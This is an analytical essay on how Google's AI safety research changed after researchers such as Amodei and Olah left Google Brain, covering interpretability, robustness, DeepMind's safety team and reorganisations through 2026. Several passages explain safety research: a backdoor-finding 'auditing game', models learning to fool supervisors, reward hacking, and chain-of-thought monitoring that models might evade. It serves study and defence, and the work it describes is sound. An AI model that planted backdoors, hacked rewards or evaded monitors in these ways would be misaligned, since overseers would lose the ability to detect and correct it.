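A falling count of papers can reflect a decision to keep research private, and MIRI is the clearest example. In 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its results private by default, and it published almost nothing that year while planning to spend about $4.8 million in 2019. OpenAI wrote in its charter the same year that it expected to publish less in future. Nothing in the reviews suggests that Google Brain adopted such a policy for safety work, but a comparison with OpenAI still has to allow for OpenAI's policy.

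Paper counts also leave out the work of persuading colleagues, such as Olah's campaign for *Concrete Problems* and Olsson's policy work. If the group mainly lost advocates, its publications would be a poor measure of the damage.

Totals also don't distinguish an influential paper from one that nobody uses. *Concrete Problems* counts as one paper for 2016, although the reviewer found dozens of papers taking up its questions within about a year. DeepMind's set of small test environments for safety also counts as one. The reviewer admired it, but found that only one of the papers citing it in the following year had used the tests. Counting citations doesn't help much, since the database's compilers warned that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper.

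### Why the counts cannot show a before and after

Researchers' moves between companies make it hard to tell which company should be credited with a paper. Tom Brown and five others wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences, which came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and Brown joined Google Brain the same year. Google Brain would get a share of that paper if papers were counted by their authors' current employers rather than by their affiliations at the time of the research. The database's compilers considered tracing every author's publications to fill gaps in their records, but decided it would take too much work, partly because researchers changed employers so often.

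The problem became worse after 2020. The review for 2021 added Anthropic, so the work of former Google Brain researchers was now split between two competitors. The reviewer also warned readers that year to assume a possible conflict of interest with every organisation it covered. After the 2023 merger, both of Google's laboratories published as Google DeepMind. The merged laboratory's total can be compared with Anthropic's or OpenAI's, but it doesn't show whether the former Google Brain side had recovered, shrunk or taken up DeepMind's research agenda.

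The period before the departures is even harder to measure. The donor reviews begin with papers from December 2015, and the database aimed for full coverage only from 2016. Amodei left around July 2016, so there are only about seven months of data from before he left, with one prominent safety paper from Google Brain. A group that averages one such paper a year, at random intervals, will publish none in about 37% of years, so publishing none in 2017 would not be surprising even if nobody had left.

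Chance explains the later gap less convincingly. A group averaging three qualifying papers a year, as Google Brain had in the 2018 review, would have about a 1 in 400 chance of publishing none in two years. But this assumes the reviewer searched equally hard each year, which is doubtful given the changes in coverage.

The record before Olah's departure is longer, running from 2016 to 2018, but the reviews mention none of Google Brain's interpretability papers from those years. Steinhardt's broader rule would extend the record to before 2016 by including the early papers on adversarial examples. Most of the added papers would be on robustness, though, the field in which Google Brain was hiring when Olah left.

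## What became of the research lines at Google Brain

What happened to particular lines of research is better evidence of what Google Brain lost than the number of papers it published. Olah's research on individual neurons moved to OpenAI between 2018 and early 2020, and two of his co-authors moved there too. Google Brain's other interpretability research and its robustness research had begun before he left and continued afterward.

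### From single neurons to circuits

An image classifier contains thousands of artificial neurons, each of which produces a number, its activation, that depends on the picture. Olah's line of research began with the question of what makes a neuron's activation high. It grew out of Mordvintsev's DeepDream, and Google Research's 2017 blog post *Feature Visualization* presented the next step as the company's own work.

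The article behind that post, *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), explained how to make a picture that strongly activates a chosen neuron. A program starts from random noise and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation. It then changes the pixels to raise the activation and repeats the process, usually 2,560 times. If the pixels can change freely, the result is mostly meaningless noise, closely related to an adversarial example. The researchers reduced this noise partly by shifting, rotating and resizing the picture slightly at each step, so that only patterns that still activated the neuron after these changes could build up.

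A single picture of this kind can mislead. One neuron's picture contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated several pictures that were required to differ, some had no eyes, and they showed that the neuron responded mainly to fur texture. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars. The researchers concluded that single neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network.

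In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) combined these pictures with attribution, an estimate of how much each part of a network contributed to its answer. They estimated this by multiplying a neuron's activation by the rate at which an answer's score rose with that activation. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, a user could see where a detector for floppy ears had responded and how much it had raised the score for "Labrador retriever". The network had tens of thousands of activations for each photograph, so the researchers also grouped those that tended to occur together. They acknowledged evidence that many attribution methods were unreliable, but thought attribution was sound between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is close to linear.

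These tools showed a network's response to one picture at a time. To get an overview, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues ran a million pictures through a classifier in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) and recorded the activations of one layer at a random position in each. A program then arranged the records on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The researchers divided the map into a grid and made a picture of the average activations in each square.

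The maps revealed mistakes that nobody had been looking for. One detector that helped the classifier recognise great white sharks responded to a shark's teeth and pink mouth, but also to the red stitching on a baseball. When the researchers pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the classifier's answer changed to "great white shark". They tested ten such additions on 1,000 photographs each, and the classifier gave the intended wrong answer about 40% of the time. Computer-generated adversarial patches work far more reliably, but people had worked out these additions by studying the inside of the network. The maps did not show how neurons combine, so the researchers could not use them to explain how the network built a shark detector from simpler parts.

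In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) took up that problem by studying circuits, small groups of neurons together with the weights between them. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one neuron excites or inhibits another. In a circuit that detects curves, for example, the positive weights from a simpler curve detector were arranged along a curve. Other circuits detected a car from its wheels and windows. As a test, the researchers set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, using only their understanding of how it worked. The resulting circuit behaved much like the original.

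This was the start of mechanistic interpretability as a distinct programme. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) distinguishes the field from other interpretability research by its ambitious reverse engineering and its strong AI safety motivation.

### Which collaborators followed Olah

For each of the four articles, the table shows where the authors worked when it came out. It leaves out Katherine Ye of Carnegie Mellon University, who co-wrote the 2018 article.

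| Date | Subject | Authors at Google | Authors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Feature visualization | Olah, Mordvintsev, Schubert | None |
| March 2018 | Building blocks | Olah, Satyanarayan (visiting), Carter, Johnson, Mordvintsev, Schubert | None |
| March 2019 | Activation atlases | Carter, Armstrong, Johnson | Olah, Schubert |
| March 2020 | Circuits | None | Olah, Schubert, Carter, Cammarata, Goh, Petrov |

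Ludwig Schubert therefore moved within about a year of the 2018 article, and Shan Carter within a year of the 2019 one. They were valuable collaborators to lose. Schubert, Olah and Mordvintsev were the three main developers of Lucid, the software that made the pictures.

The work continued at Google for a time after Olah left. Carter wrote most of the 2019 article, ran most of its experiments and announced it that year in a post of the same name on Google's research blog. According to OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, a Google employee also helped coordinate the project from Google's side. Olah contributed technical ideas and writing from OpenAI. If Carter had stayed, Google might have kept a small group that worked with Olah's, much as DeepMind's safety team worked with Amodei's.

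Olah later described his departure as amicable, and the acknowledgements of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* support his account. In March 2018, while he still worked at Google Brain, he and his co-authors thanked Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado for the "supportive environment" there. Hindsight could not have influenced what they wrote, although authors seldom criticise their managers in print.

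Research on circuits had barely begun when Olah left Google for OpenAI in 2018. *Zoom In* dates his first attempts to understand neurons through their weights to that year. Three of the paper's six authors, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov, had written none of the earlier articles. Goh discovered the first recurring pattern in the circuits, and Cammarata studied much larger circuits and produced the detailed account of curve detectors. Even if Google had kept Olah, Schubert and Carter, it might not have produced this work without giving them more colleagues.

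OpenAI also let Olah work openly, as he had wanted. The circuits research appeared as a series of short articles in Distill, an online journal he had co-founded, and the collaborators discussed it in a chat channel that outsiders could join. Of the nine contributors Distill lists for the series, only Olah, Schubert and Carter had written any of the three earlier articles. Mordvintsev, whose experiments had started this line of research, was not a contributor, though *Zoom In* acknowledges a debt to him.

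Researchers at Google continued to study what happens inside networks, but at a different scale. In 2017 Justin Gilmer helped develop a method for comparing what whole layers represent in different networks. In 2019 Been Kim, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas co-wrote a study of how the language model BERT arranges information internally. Neither project traced a network's calculation neuron by neuron. Work of that kind appears to have ended at Google Brain when Carter left, although Lucid was public and anyone at the company could still have used it. DeepMind, Google's other laboratory, was at least following the research, since Olah's group discussed it with Tom McGrath there.

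At OpenAI, Olah's team tied its research closely to AGI safety. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger describes an "auditing game" that the team used to measure its progress. One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it classifies any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher has to find the alteration using only interpretability tools. The hope was that developers could one day check a powerful system this way before releasing it. Hubinger wrote the account after long exchanges with Olah but presents it as an interpretation of Olah's views.

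The approach Google had given up was promising, but when Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 it was still far from that goal and was not yet a working safety tool. The following year he said, in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The largest language models had hundreds of billions.

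### The interpretability research that stayed

Kim's research at Google Brain began with a question from the user instead of a neuron. Someone might want to know, for instance, whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, answered such questions with concept activation vectors:

1. The user collects pictures of the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures.
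2. The network processes both sets, and the user records the activations in one layer.
3. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The direction at right angles to the boundary is the concept activation vector, *v*.
4. For each photograph *x* of a zebra, the method calculates how the zebra score *h* would change if the layer's activations *f(x)* moved slightly in that direction. This sensitivity is *S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v*, where *∇h* is the rate of change of the score with respect to each activation.
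5. The final score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S(x)* is positive.

Any set of pictures produces a vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times. They rejected a concept unless its score differed consistently from 0.5, the value expected if the concept had no particular influence. The method confirmed that stripes mattered for recognising zebras and red for fire engines. It also showed that the concept "female" was highly relevant to recognising aprons, although nobody had trained the classifier to use that concept.

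To check the method against a known answer, the researchers trained networks on captioned photographs, such as a taxi with the word "cab" written at the bottom. In some training sets, many of the captions were wrong. The researchers then tested each network without the captions to see whether it had relied on the picture or the words. The concept scores closely matched these results.

They ran the same test on saliency maps, a popular kind of explanation that highlights the pixels supposedly most important to a classifier. Fifty people looked at the maps and judged whether the picture or the caption had mattered more to the classifier. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

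Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues investigated why such maps mislead in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Five of the six authors gave Google addresses, and the sixth, Julius Adebayo, did the work during a Google residency. They reasoned that an explanation of what a network has learned should change if the network loses what it learned. In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels. The network could memorise the training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones.

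Two widely used methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed. In the first test, their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using the classifier. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Other methods gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several layers, but the measured similarity to the original map fell to zero almost immediately when the comparison distinguished positive from negative influence. A person inspecting these maps could have accepted them as explanations of a network whose weights were random.

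Both papers had a lasting influence. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), which covers attacks on explanation tools, calls concept activation vectors a popular technique, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains it in detail. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) credits the sanity checks with bringing a fresh perspective to evaluating saliency methods, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applied the random-weights test to a new kind of image model. Kim also kept working on the subject. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) cites a 2020 paper by Adebayo, Kim and others on using explanations to debug models.

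Kim and colleagues had different aims from Olah's. They wanted a tool that people with little knowledge of machine learning could apply to a finished model. They applied it to a system that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The system often rated mild cases as moderate, and the method showed that the system gave weight to a type of aneurysm more typical of moderate disease. A doctor who saw the result said she would want to tell the model to pay less attention to that sign, a judgment she could make without knowing how the network did its calculations.

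The work that stayed at Google Brain could test a model only for concepts that somebody had already thought of, so it was less suited to discovering unknown problems than to checking for known ones. Olah's group found neurons that respond when one side of an area has fine detail and the other is smooth, which seems to help a network find the edges of objects against a blurred background. The researchers had not expected such neurons, so they would not have collected examples to test for them. This limitation matters a great deal for AGI safety, because a dangerous system might use a concept that nobody has anticipated.

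The two groups had close ties before Olah left. Kim and colleagues used DeepDream code from Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* compares its method of attributing answers to groups of neurons with that of Kim and colleagues. Gilmer co-wrote the paper on concept vectors and edited Olah's article for Distill. Google Brain lost this exchange of ideas as well as the research.

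### Robustness research after 2018

By 2018 Google Brain's robustness researchers were criticising the field that some of them had helped to create. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) cited 70 papers that treated resistance to small changes in an input as a form of security. In a typical paper, an attacker may alter each pixel of a picture only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues argued that these papers studied "toy games" that did not correspond to any specific security problem.

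Their main example was someone illegally streaming a boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture, add a border or film a television screen. Viewers will put up with obvious changes as long as they can follow the fight, so a filter that resists only invisible changes offers little protection. An attacker trying to fool a voice assistant must instead use a sound that won't make anyone in the room suspicious, but it need not resemble any particular recording.

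Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to state explicitly whether the attacker needs one particular error or any error, how much the attacker knows about the model, whether the attacker or the defender moves first, and what inputs the attacker may use. The permitted inputs ranged from changes that nobody could detect to any input at all. Gilmer and colleagues also described adversarial examples as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once someone optimises for it. Reward hacking, one of the problems in *Concrete Problems*, follows the same pattern, because a system that maximises an imperfect reward finds the places where the reward and the designer's intention differ.

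The bird-and-bicycle contest came two months later and dropped the rule that attacks could make only small changes. Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up round in which defences would face a fixed set of attacks. After that they would choose promising defences every few weeks and pay a small prize to the first team that broke one. The contest did not meet Gilmer's standard of a realistic threat, since no real attacker needs to disguise a bicycle as a bird. Its purpose was to find out whether anyone could build a system that never makes a confident mistake on an easy task.

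Olah's line of research and this one continued to influence each other after he changed employers. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* cites the contest and presents the baseball trick as part of the same move away from tiny pixel changes.

Robustness research at Google continued after two of its leading figures left, Brown to return to OpenAI and Goodfellow to join Apple. Gilmer co-authored AugMix, a 2019 method for making image classifiers more reliable. In 2020 a large team led by Alexander D'Amour at Google published a study of underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently in new conditions. The team found the problem in vision, language and medical models, even when the models differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training, so ordinary tests could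 not show which models would be safe to use.

This was closely related to distributional shift, another of the five problems from 2016. The researchers found that good test results do not show that a model has learned the rule its designers intended. They were concerned with practical systems such as medical software, not AGI, but the finding applies to both.

### What happened to the other problems of 2016

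Google Brain's record on the rest of *Concrete Problems* is much thinner. Of the remaining problems, its researchers wrote most about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system with limited human attention. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* notes that when a model is trained with human feedback, its faults may not appear in the situations that people happen to judge. It suggests that people could also give feedback on how the model reached its decisions, but warns that this might backfire, because training would then reward the model for looking right in the interface people use to inspect it, and the model might learn to fool its supervisors.

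The proposal was a single paragraph with no experiment behind it. Olah and his co-authors had discussed the connection between interpretability and safety with Amodei and Christiano at OpenAI, and with Brown and Olsson. Olah left Google within months of publishing the proposal. Olsson did not describe the music and art teams' work with human preferences as research on supervising powerful systems. The main experiments and proposals on oversight came from OpenAI and DeepMind.

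The donor reviews include no Google Brain papers on side effects or reward tampering, but the reviews are incomplete, so this is only weak evidence that the group did nothing on these problems. Researchers can also work on safety problems under different names. For example, teaching a robot to practise without breaking anything is work on safe exploration, even if the resulting paper doesn't mention AI safety.

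There is no sign that Google Brain had a team working on side effects or reward hacking, so it would be wrong to say that this research stopped when Amodei left in 2016. But Google Brain did lose the person most likely to start such a team.

### A lost agenda or a separate programme

One interpretation is that the few people who believed in a research agenda took all of it with them when they left Google Brain. Olah's line of research fits this well, since he, Schubert and Carter were all at OpenAI by March 2020, and research on circuits then grew there. Work on oversight fits too, although Google Brain had done little of it to begin with.

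Google Brain had another safety programme, covering concept vectors, tests of explanations and more realistic forms of robustness. It is better described as a programme that ran alongside Olah's and outlasted it than as a replacement. Kim's paper on concept vectors appeared in November 2017, the same month as *Feature Visualization*, and Goodfellow had studied adversarial examples before Amodei left. Kim and Gilmer seem to have continued with subjects they had already chosen.

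The difference in size may explain why the research on adversarial examples survived and Olah's line did not. Enough people worked on adversarial examples for the research to continue after Brown and Goodfellow left, while Olah's line depended on a handful of people, three of whom moved. If size was the reason, Google Brain could have protected Olah's line by hiring even two or three more people to work on it before 2018.

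Google's staffing and project records could settle much of this. If managers turned down requests to hire for Olah's line, or moved Carter's remaining collaborators to other work, Google chose to let the agenda go. If they advertised for replacements and found nobody, the departures caused the loss, because so few people could do the job. If new staff joined Kim's or Gilmer's projects on money that had previously paid for Olah's, that would be evidence of a true replacement. Publications from after 2020 would help less, since the dismissals on Google's AI ethics team that winter could also have affected what the company's researchers chose to study.

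## How Google organised its safety work, from two laboratories to one and after

Google Brain seems never to have had a formal AGI safety team. Amodei and Olah wrote about the subject alongside other work, and Olsson said in 2018 that very little of the work there was called AI safety. DeepMind had a team, and Google's AGI safety research today descends from it. The departures from Google Brain may help explain why it had no comparable group when the two laboratories merged.

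### DeepMind's team before the merger

DeepMind already had a safety team by July 2017, before Olah left Google Brain. Amodei had left a year earlier, so his departure could have prompted DeepMind to form the team, but it probably didn't. DeepMind had aimed at general AI from the start, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, recalled in *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023) that many people thought the idea far-fetched when the laboratory opened in 2010. That aim gave DeepMind its own reasons to study what could go wrong. Amodei also left no safety group in California for DeepMind to replace.

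Before the merger, DeepMind called the whole group Technical AGI Safety. A recruitment notice from that time, *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, describes two of its subteams. The Alignment Team looked for ways to stop an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. The Scalable Alignment Team worked on cases where people struggle to know what they want from a very capable system. It hoped to remove errors, biases and deception that people would normally miss, which is close to the problem of scalable oversight in *Concrete Problems*. Irving, who had left Google Brain for OpenAI, led the Scalable Alignment Team. According to LawZero, it covered general AGI safety and the safety of large language models.

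The team's later figures allow a rough estimate of its size before the merger. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, published in August 2024, reported that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. When a reader asked for a headcount, a team member replied that anything between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. Dividing that range by the combined growth (1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.9) gives about 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023. Even the lower figure is about five times the number of Google Brain researchers who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*.

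The arrival of powerful language models explains when DeepMind's safety team grew much better than the earlier departures from Google do. The team nearly doubled between the start of 2023 and August 2024, about five years after Olah left. Nolan (2026) recounts in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google was then trying to catch up with OpenAI, having declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in late 2022. If Google had turned to DeepMind because it had lost its own people, the team should have grown soon after 2016 or 2018. The donor reviews give no sign of this, since DeepMind's list of works shrank between 2018 and 2020.

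Google might still have gained a second team if Amodei or Olah had stayed, but only if it had let one of them build it. Olah's account of his talks with Dean suggests that Google would not have built one around his research.

### The dismissals from the Ethical AI team

Google lost a different group of researchers in the winter of 2020 to 2021. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led its Ethical AI team, which studied bias and other harms from AI systems. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while the company referred to her "exit", according to *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team*. Members of the team demanded that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reinstate her, and more than 2,600 employees signed a letter of solidarity.

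In February 2021 Google put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described this as a move to stabilise the groups. Croak's new centre took charge of the Ethical AI team and coordinated research on fairness and bias across ten teams. The day after announcing the centre, Google dismissed Mitchell, whom it had been investigating for allegedly copying company files.

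Gebru and Mitchell's departures came too late to explain the earlier gaps in Google Brain's work. Brain was already missing from the donor reviews of 2019 and 2020, and Olah's closest collaborators had left by March 2020. Gebru and Mitchell led fairness research, which is safety research only in the broad sense, so Google did not lose work on circuits, side effects or reward hacking when they left.

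The dismissals better explain any weakness between 2021 and the merger. Gebru's dispute was about publishing criticism of a technology that Google was developing, and a colleague who watched it could reasonably have avoided the subject afterwards or looked for another employer. If Google Brain published little on the dangers of language models in those years, that caution might be the reason, rather than the departures of Amodei and Olah. Published papers are a poor test of this because they exclude work that researchers abandoned or managers held back. Google's records of its internal paper reviews would be a better test.

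### The merger of April 2023

Google announced on 20 April 2023 that it would combine Google Brain and DeepMind, mostly citing speed. In *Google DeepMind*, the published staff messages from Pichai and Hassabis, Pichai said that combining both groups' talent in one team, backed by Google's computing resources, would significantly accelerate progress. Hassabis wanted faster work, closer collaboration and simpler decisions. The first joint project was to be a series of powerful models that could handle several kinds of data, which became Gemini.

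Both men also promised to build more capable systems safely and responsibly, but neither mentioned a shortage of safety researchers at Google Brain. Companies seldom admit such weaknesses in announcements, so the omission proves little by itself. Pichai gave the same kind of reason a year later, though, when he told staff that the merger had helped accelerate Gemini. These statements give little support to the idea that Google merged the laboratories to repair its safety research.

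Hassabis became chief executive of the new unit. Dean, who had led Google Brain, became chief scientist of both Google DeepMind and Google Research, the larger division that had included Google Brain. Neither message named any safety staff from either side. A later recruitment notice, *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, is better evidence of where the AGI safety researchers came from. According to the notice, the present team evolved from the Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams, which had both belonged to DeepMind.

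Google Brain can have added only a few people to that team, unless others left in the same year. The team grew by 39% in 2023 from a base of between 16 and 26 people, a gain of six to ten, including any outside hires. The estimate of 30 to 50 staff in 2024 left out people working on adversarial robustness and the safety of current products. Google Brain's main strength in safety was robustness, so its specialists could have joined Google DeepMind without being counted in the AGI safety team's figures.

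Responsible AI research did not join the merged laboratory at first. Pichai left it in Google Research, alongside privacy, health and quantum computing.

### The changes of 2024

In February 2024 Google DeepMind set up an AI Safety and Alignment organisation under Anca Dragan, a computer scientist from Berkeley. By August it had three parts. The AGI Safety and Alignment Team worked on the most severe risks, Gemini Safety trained Google's current models to behave safely, and Voices of All in Alignment studied how to align models with people who hold different values. Dragan led the AGI safety team with Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr, and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg was its executive sponsor. None of the five had moved between Google Brain and OpenAI in the 2010s.

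Two months after Dragan's organisation began, Google reversed its decision about the Responsible AI teams. Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that these teams would move from Google Research to Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to the company's central Trust and Safety group, where Google was spending more on testing. Pichai said the changes would make it clearer who was responsible for what.

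DeepMind's safety researchers also wrote policy for the rest of the company, leading the work on Google's Frontier Safety Framework. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model might be able to help cause severe harm, and sets out the protections that Google would consider at each. To find out whether a model is near such a level, the team runs dangerous capability evaluations, which test what the model can do in areas such as cyberattacks.

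Some commentators objected that the first version of the framework contained no commitments. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, the team agreed that it had none, but replied that the science was at an early stage and that the team had in practice tested Gemini 1.5 and found enough evidence to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. Outsiders therefore had to trust that the team would keep its influence inside Google, because the framework did not oblige the company to run the same tests on the next model.

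### What the AGI safety team does now

Shah now leads the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes it as the laboratory's main group for technical research on existential risk. The summary lists seven research areas but gives no headcount, so the 2024 range of 30 to 50 people remains the latest figure.

The team set out its general plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in 2025. The plan divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. To prevent misuse, it recommends that developers identify which models have dangerous abilities and restrict access to them. To address misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend, it recommends that developers first try to train a model that does what people want, then monitor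 and restrict the model in case the training has failed.

Much of the recent work on monitoring concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. Shah and Farquhar's team argued that monitors can use this text on hard tasks, because a model has to write out the relevant steps when a task needs long reasoning. Other researchers had found that the text often misrepresents how a model reached its answer, and many had concluded that it was useless for safety. The team argued that the misleading cases were mostly easy tasks, which a model can do without writing anything down. In the team's experiments, models struggled to evade monitors on tasks that needed long reasoning. The argument would fail for a model that could do a great deal of reasoning without writing it out, so the team also devised a way to measure how much a new kind of model could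 do.

The team also works on two of the problems from *Concrete Problems*. It studies scalable oversight under the name "amplified oversight", and it has a training method called MONA to counter reward hacking. With ordinary training, an agent can learn a trick in which several harmless-looking steps lead to an undeserved reward. With MONA, the agent learns only from the immediate result of each step and from a supervisor's opinion of whether that step will prove useful later. The trick then earns no reward, even if the supervisor would never have noticed it. However, the agent can follow only those long plans whose benefits the supervisor can foresee.

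Google therefore has a sustained programme on subjects that Google Brain had barely begun to study. Its influence is harder to judge, because the account comes from the people who run it. For example, Shah and Farquhar believe they helped persuade the industry that the chain of thought is worth preserving, but they wrote the main position paper on it with several other organisations. They also published their account together with a recruitment notice. The account is more convincing where it reports failures, including the team's disappointment with its main interpretability method.

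### Irving and Nanda

Two of the people who shaped this programme had worked for Google's competitors. One of them, Irving, went from Google Brain to OpenAI and then, probably in 2019, to DeepMind. At OpenAI he had helped to propose research on debate between AI systems. In 2026, more than two years after he left Google DeepMind, its amplified oversight group devoted most of its effort to that research.

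In debate, a dishonest debater can break an easy problem into many hard ones, one of which contains a mistake that the honest opponent cannot find. In the group's new version, called prover-estimator debate, the opponent only has to estimate the probability that each part is true. To continue the argument, the dishonest debater must say which estimate is unreasonable, but it cannot, because it doesn't know which part is wrong either.

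Neel Nanda worked with Olah at Anthropic before coming to DeepMind, where he leads mechanistic interpretability. Olah's group had described in 2017 how a single neuron may respond to cats, foxes and cars. Nanda's team at first concentrated on sparse autoencoders, which address this problem. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations *x* as a sum, *x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …*. Each *d* is a direction learned in training, each *f* is the strength of that direction for the current input, and *b* is a constant. Training rewards an accurate sum but penalises the use of many directions at once, so only a few strengths are above zero for any input. Researchers hope that each direction will stand for a single concept.

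Nanda's team published two designs that improved the trade-off between accuracy and the number of directions in use. In blinded comparisons, people found the directions from the new designs as easy to interpret as those from the old ones. The team also released autoencoders for every layer of two of Google's open models, so academics could study them without training their own.

But the team got mainly negative results when it tried to use sparse autoencoders for practical tasks, and it moved most of its effort elsewhere. Nanda has grown more pessimistic about ambitious mechanistic interpretability since the middle of 2024, according to *Neel Nanda*, a profile by MATS, which trains safety researchers. His talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) drew on Anthropic's research into whether a Claude model detected that it was being tested. In that research, adding a chosen direction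 to the model's activations had worked better than more complex methods. He now wants researchers to choose a concrete safety goal, find a task that stands in for it, and keep whichever method does best on that task.

Google also formed a subteam to put interpretability into its products, and announced it in *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is hiring for Applied Interpretability*. The clearest practical result of Google's mechanistic interpretability work so far is a set of probes that help detect misuse of Gemini. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a property in a network's activations. Kim's concept vectors at Google Brain relied on the same kind of classifier in 2017. These probes therefore resemble the research that stayed at Google Brain more than the research that left with Olah.

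Irving and Nanda are evidence that Google recovered some of what it had lost. Irving gained experience leading safety research at OpenAI, and Nanda worked at Anthropic alongside Olah, who had started the circuits work. Google had to wait several years to benefit from their experience, and the benefit went to DeepMind. If Olah had built his group at Google, researchers like Nanda might have learned the subject there from the beginning.

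Irving also left Google. He writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he left DeepMind for the British government's AI Security Institute in December 2023 and started work there the following April. In *Why I joined AISI*, he said he still considered technical work critically important but thought coordination was short of resources. He became the institute's chief scientist and later left to move back to the San Francisco area for family reasons. He is now co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit for research on aligning systems far more capable than people, according to 80,000 Hours. Its founding announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, lists two other members of the institute's alignment staff among the founders. Nanda remains at Google DeepMind and has mentored about 50 researchers through MATS.

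### August and September 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up daily management of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, published with Pichai, he said he wanted time to think about the larger picture as AGI approached. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Dean left the same day to start a research company. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* names Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain, among the colleagues who went with him.

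Some employees took the changes as a loss of independence. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* points out that Hassabis had been a chief executive, while Kavukcuoglu has a lesser title. Engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. The engineers were few and spoke anonymously, but the change in reporting lines is documented.

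A few weeks later, news broke that Google would move about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility from Google DeepMind to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the move to early September. The Wall Street Journal first reported the plan, after seeing an internal email and discussions on a staff message board, and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarises its report. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect people psychologically.

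Members of the team feared losing some of their independence and seeing less of what Gemini's developers were doing. Without that contact, they might not know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in Google DeepMind, but the company refused. Google answered that many of its teams work on safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

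The staff's objection closely matches the reason Pichai gave for the opposite move in 2024. The table compares the main transfers.

| Date | Group | Destination | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation | Global affairs | More centralised governance across products |
| April 2023 | Google Brain | Google DeepMind | Faster progress with combined talent and computing power |
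| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams in Google Research | Google DeepMind | Closeness to the development of models |
| September 2026 (planned) | AI responsibility team of about 90 | Global affairs | Closer links between responsibility teams |

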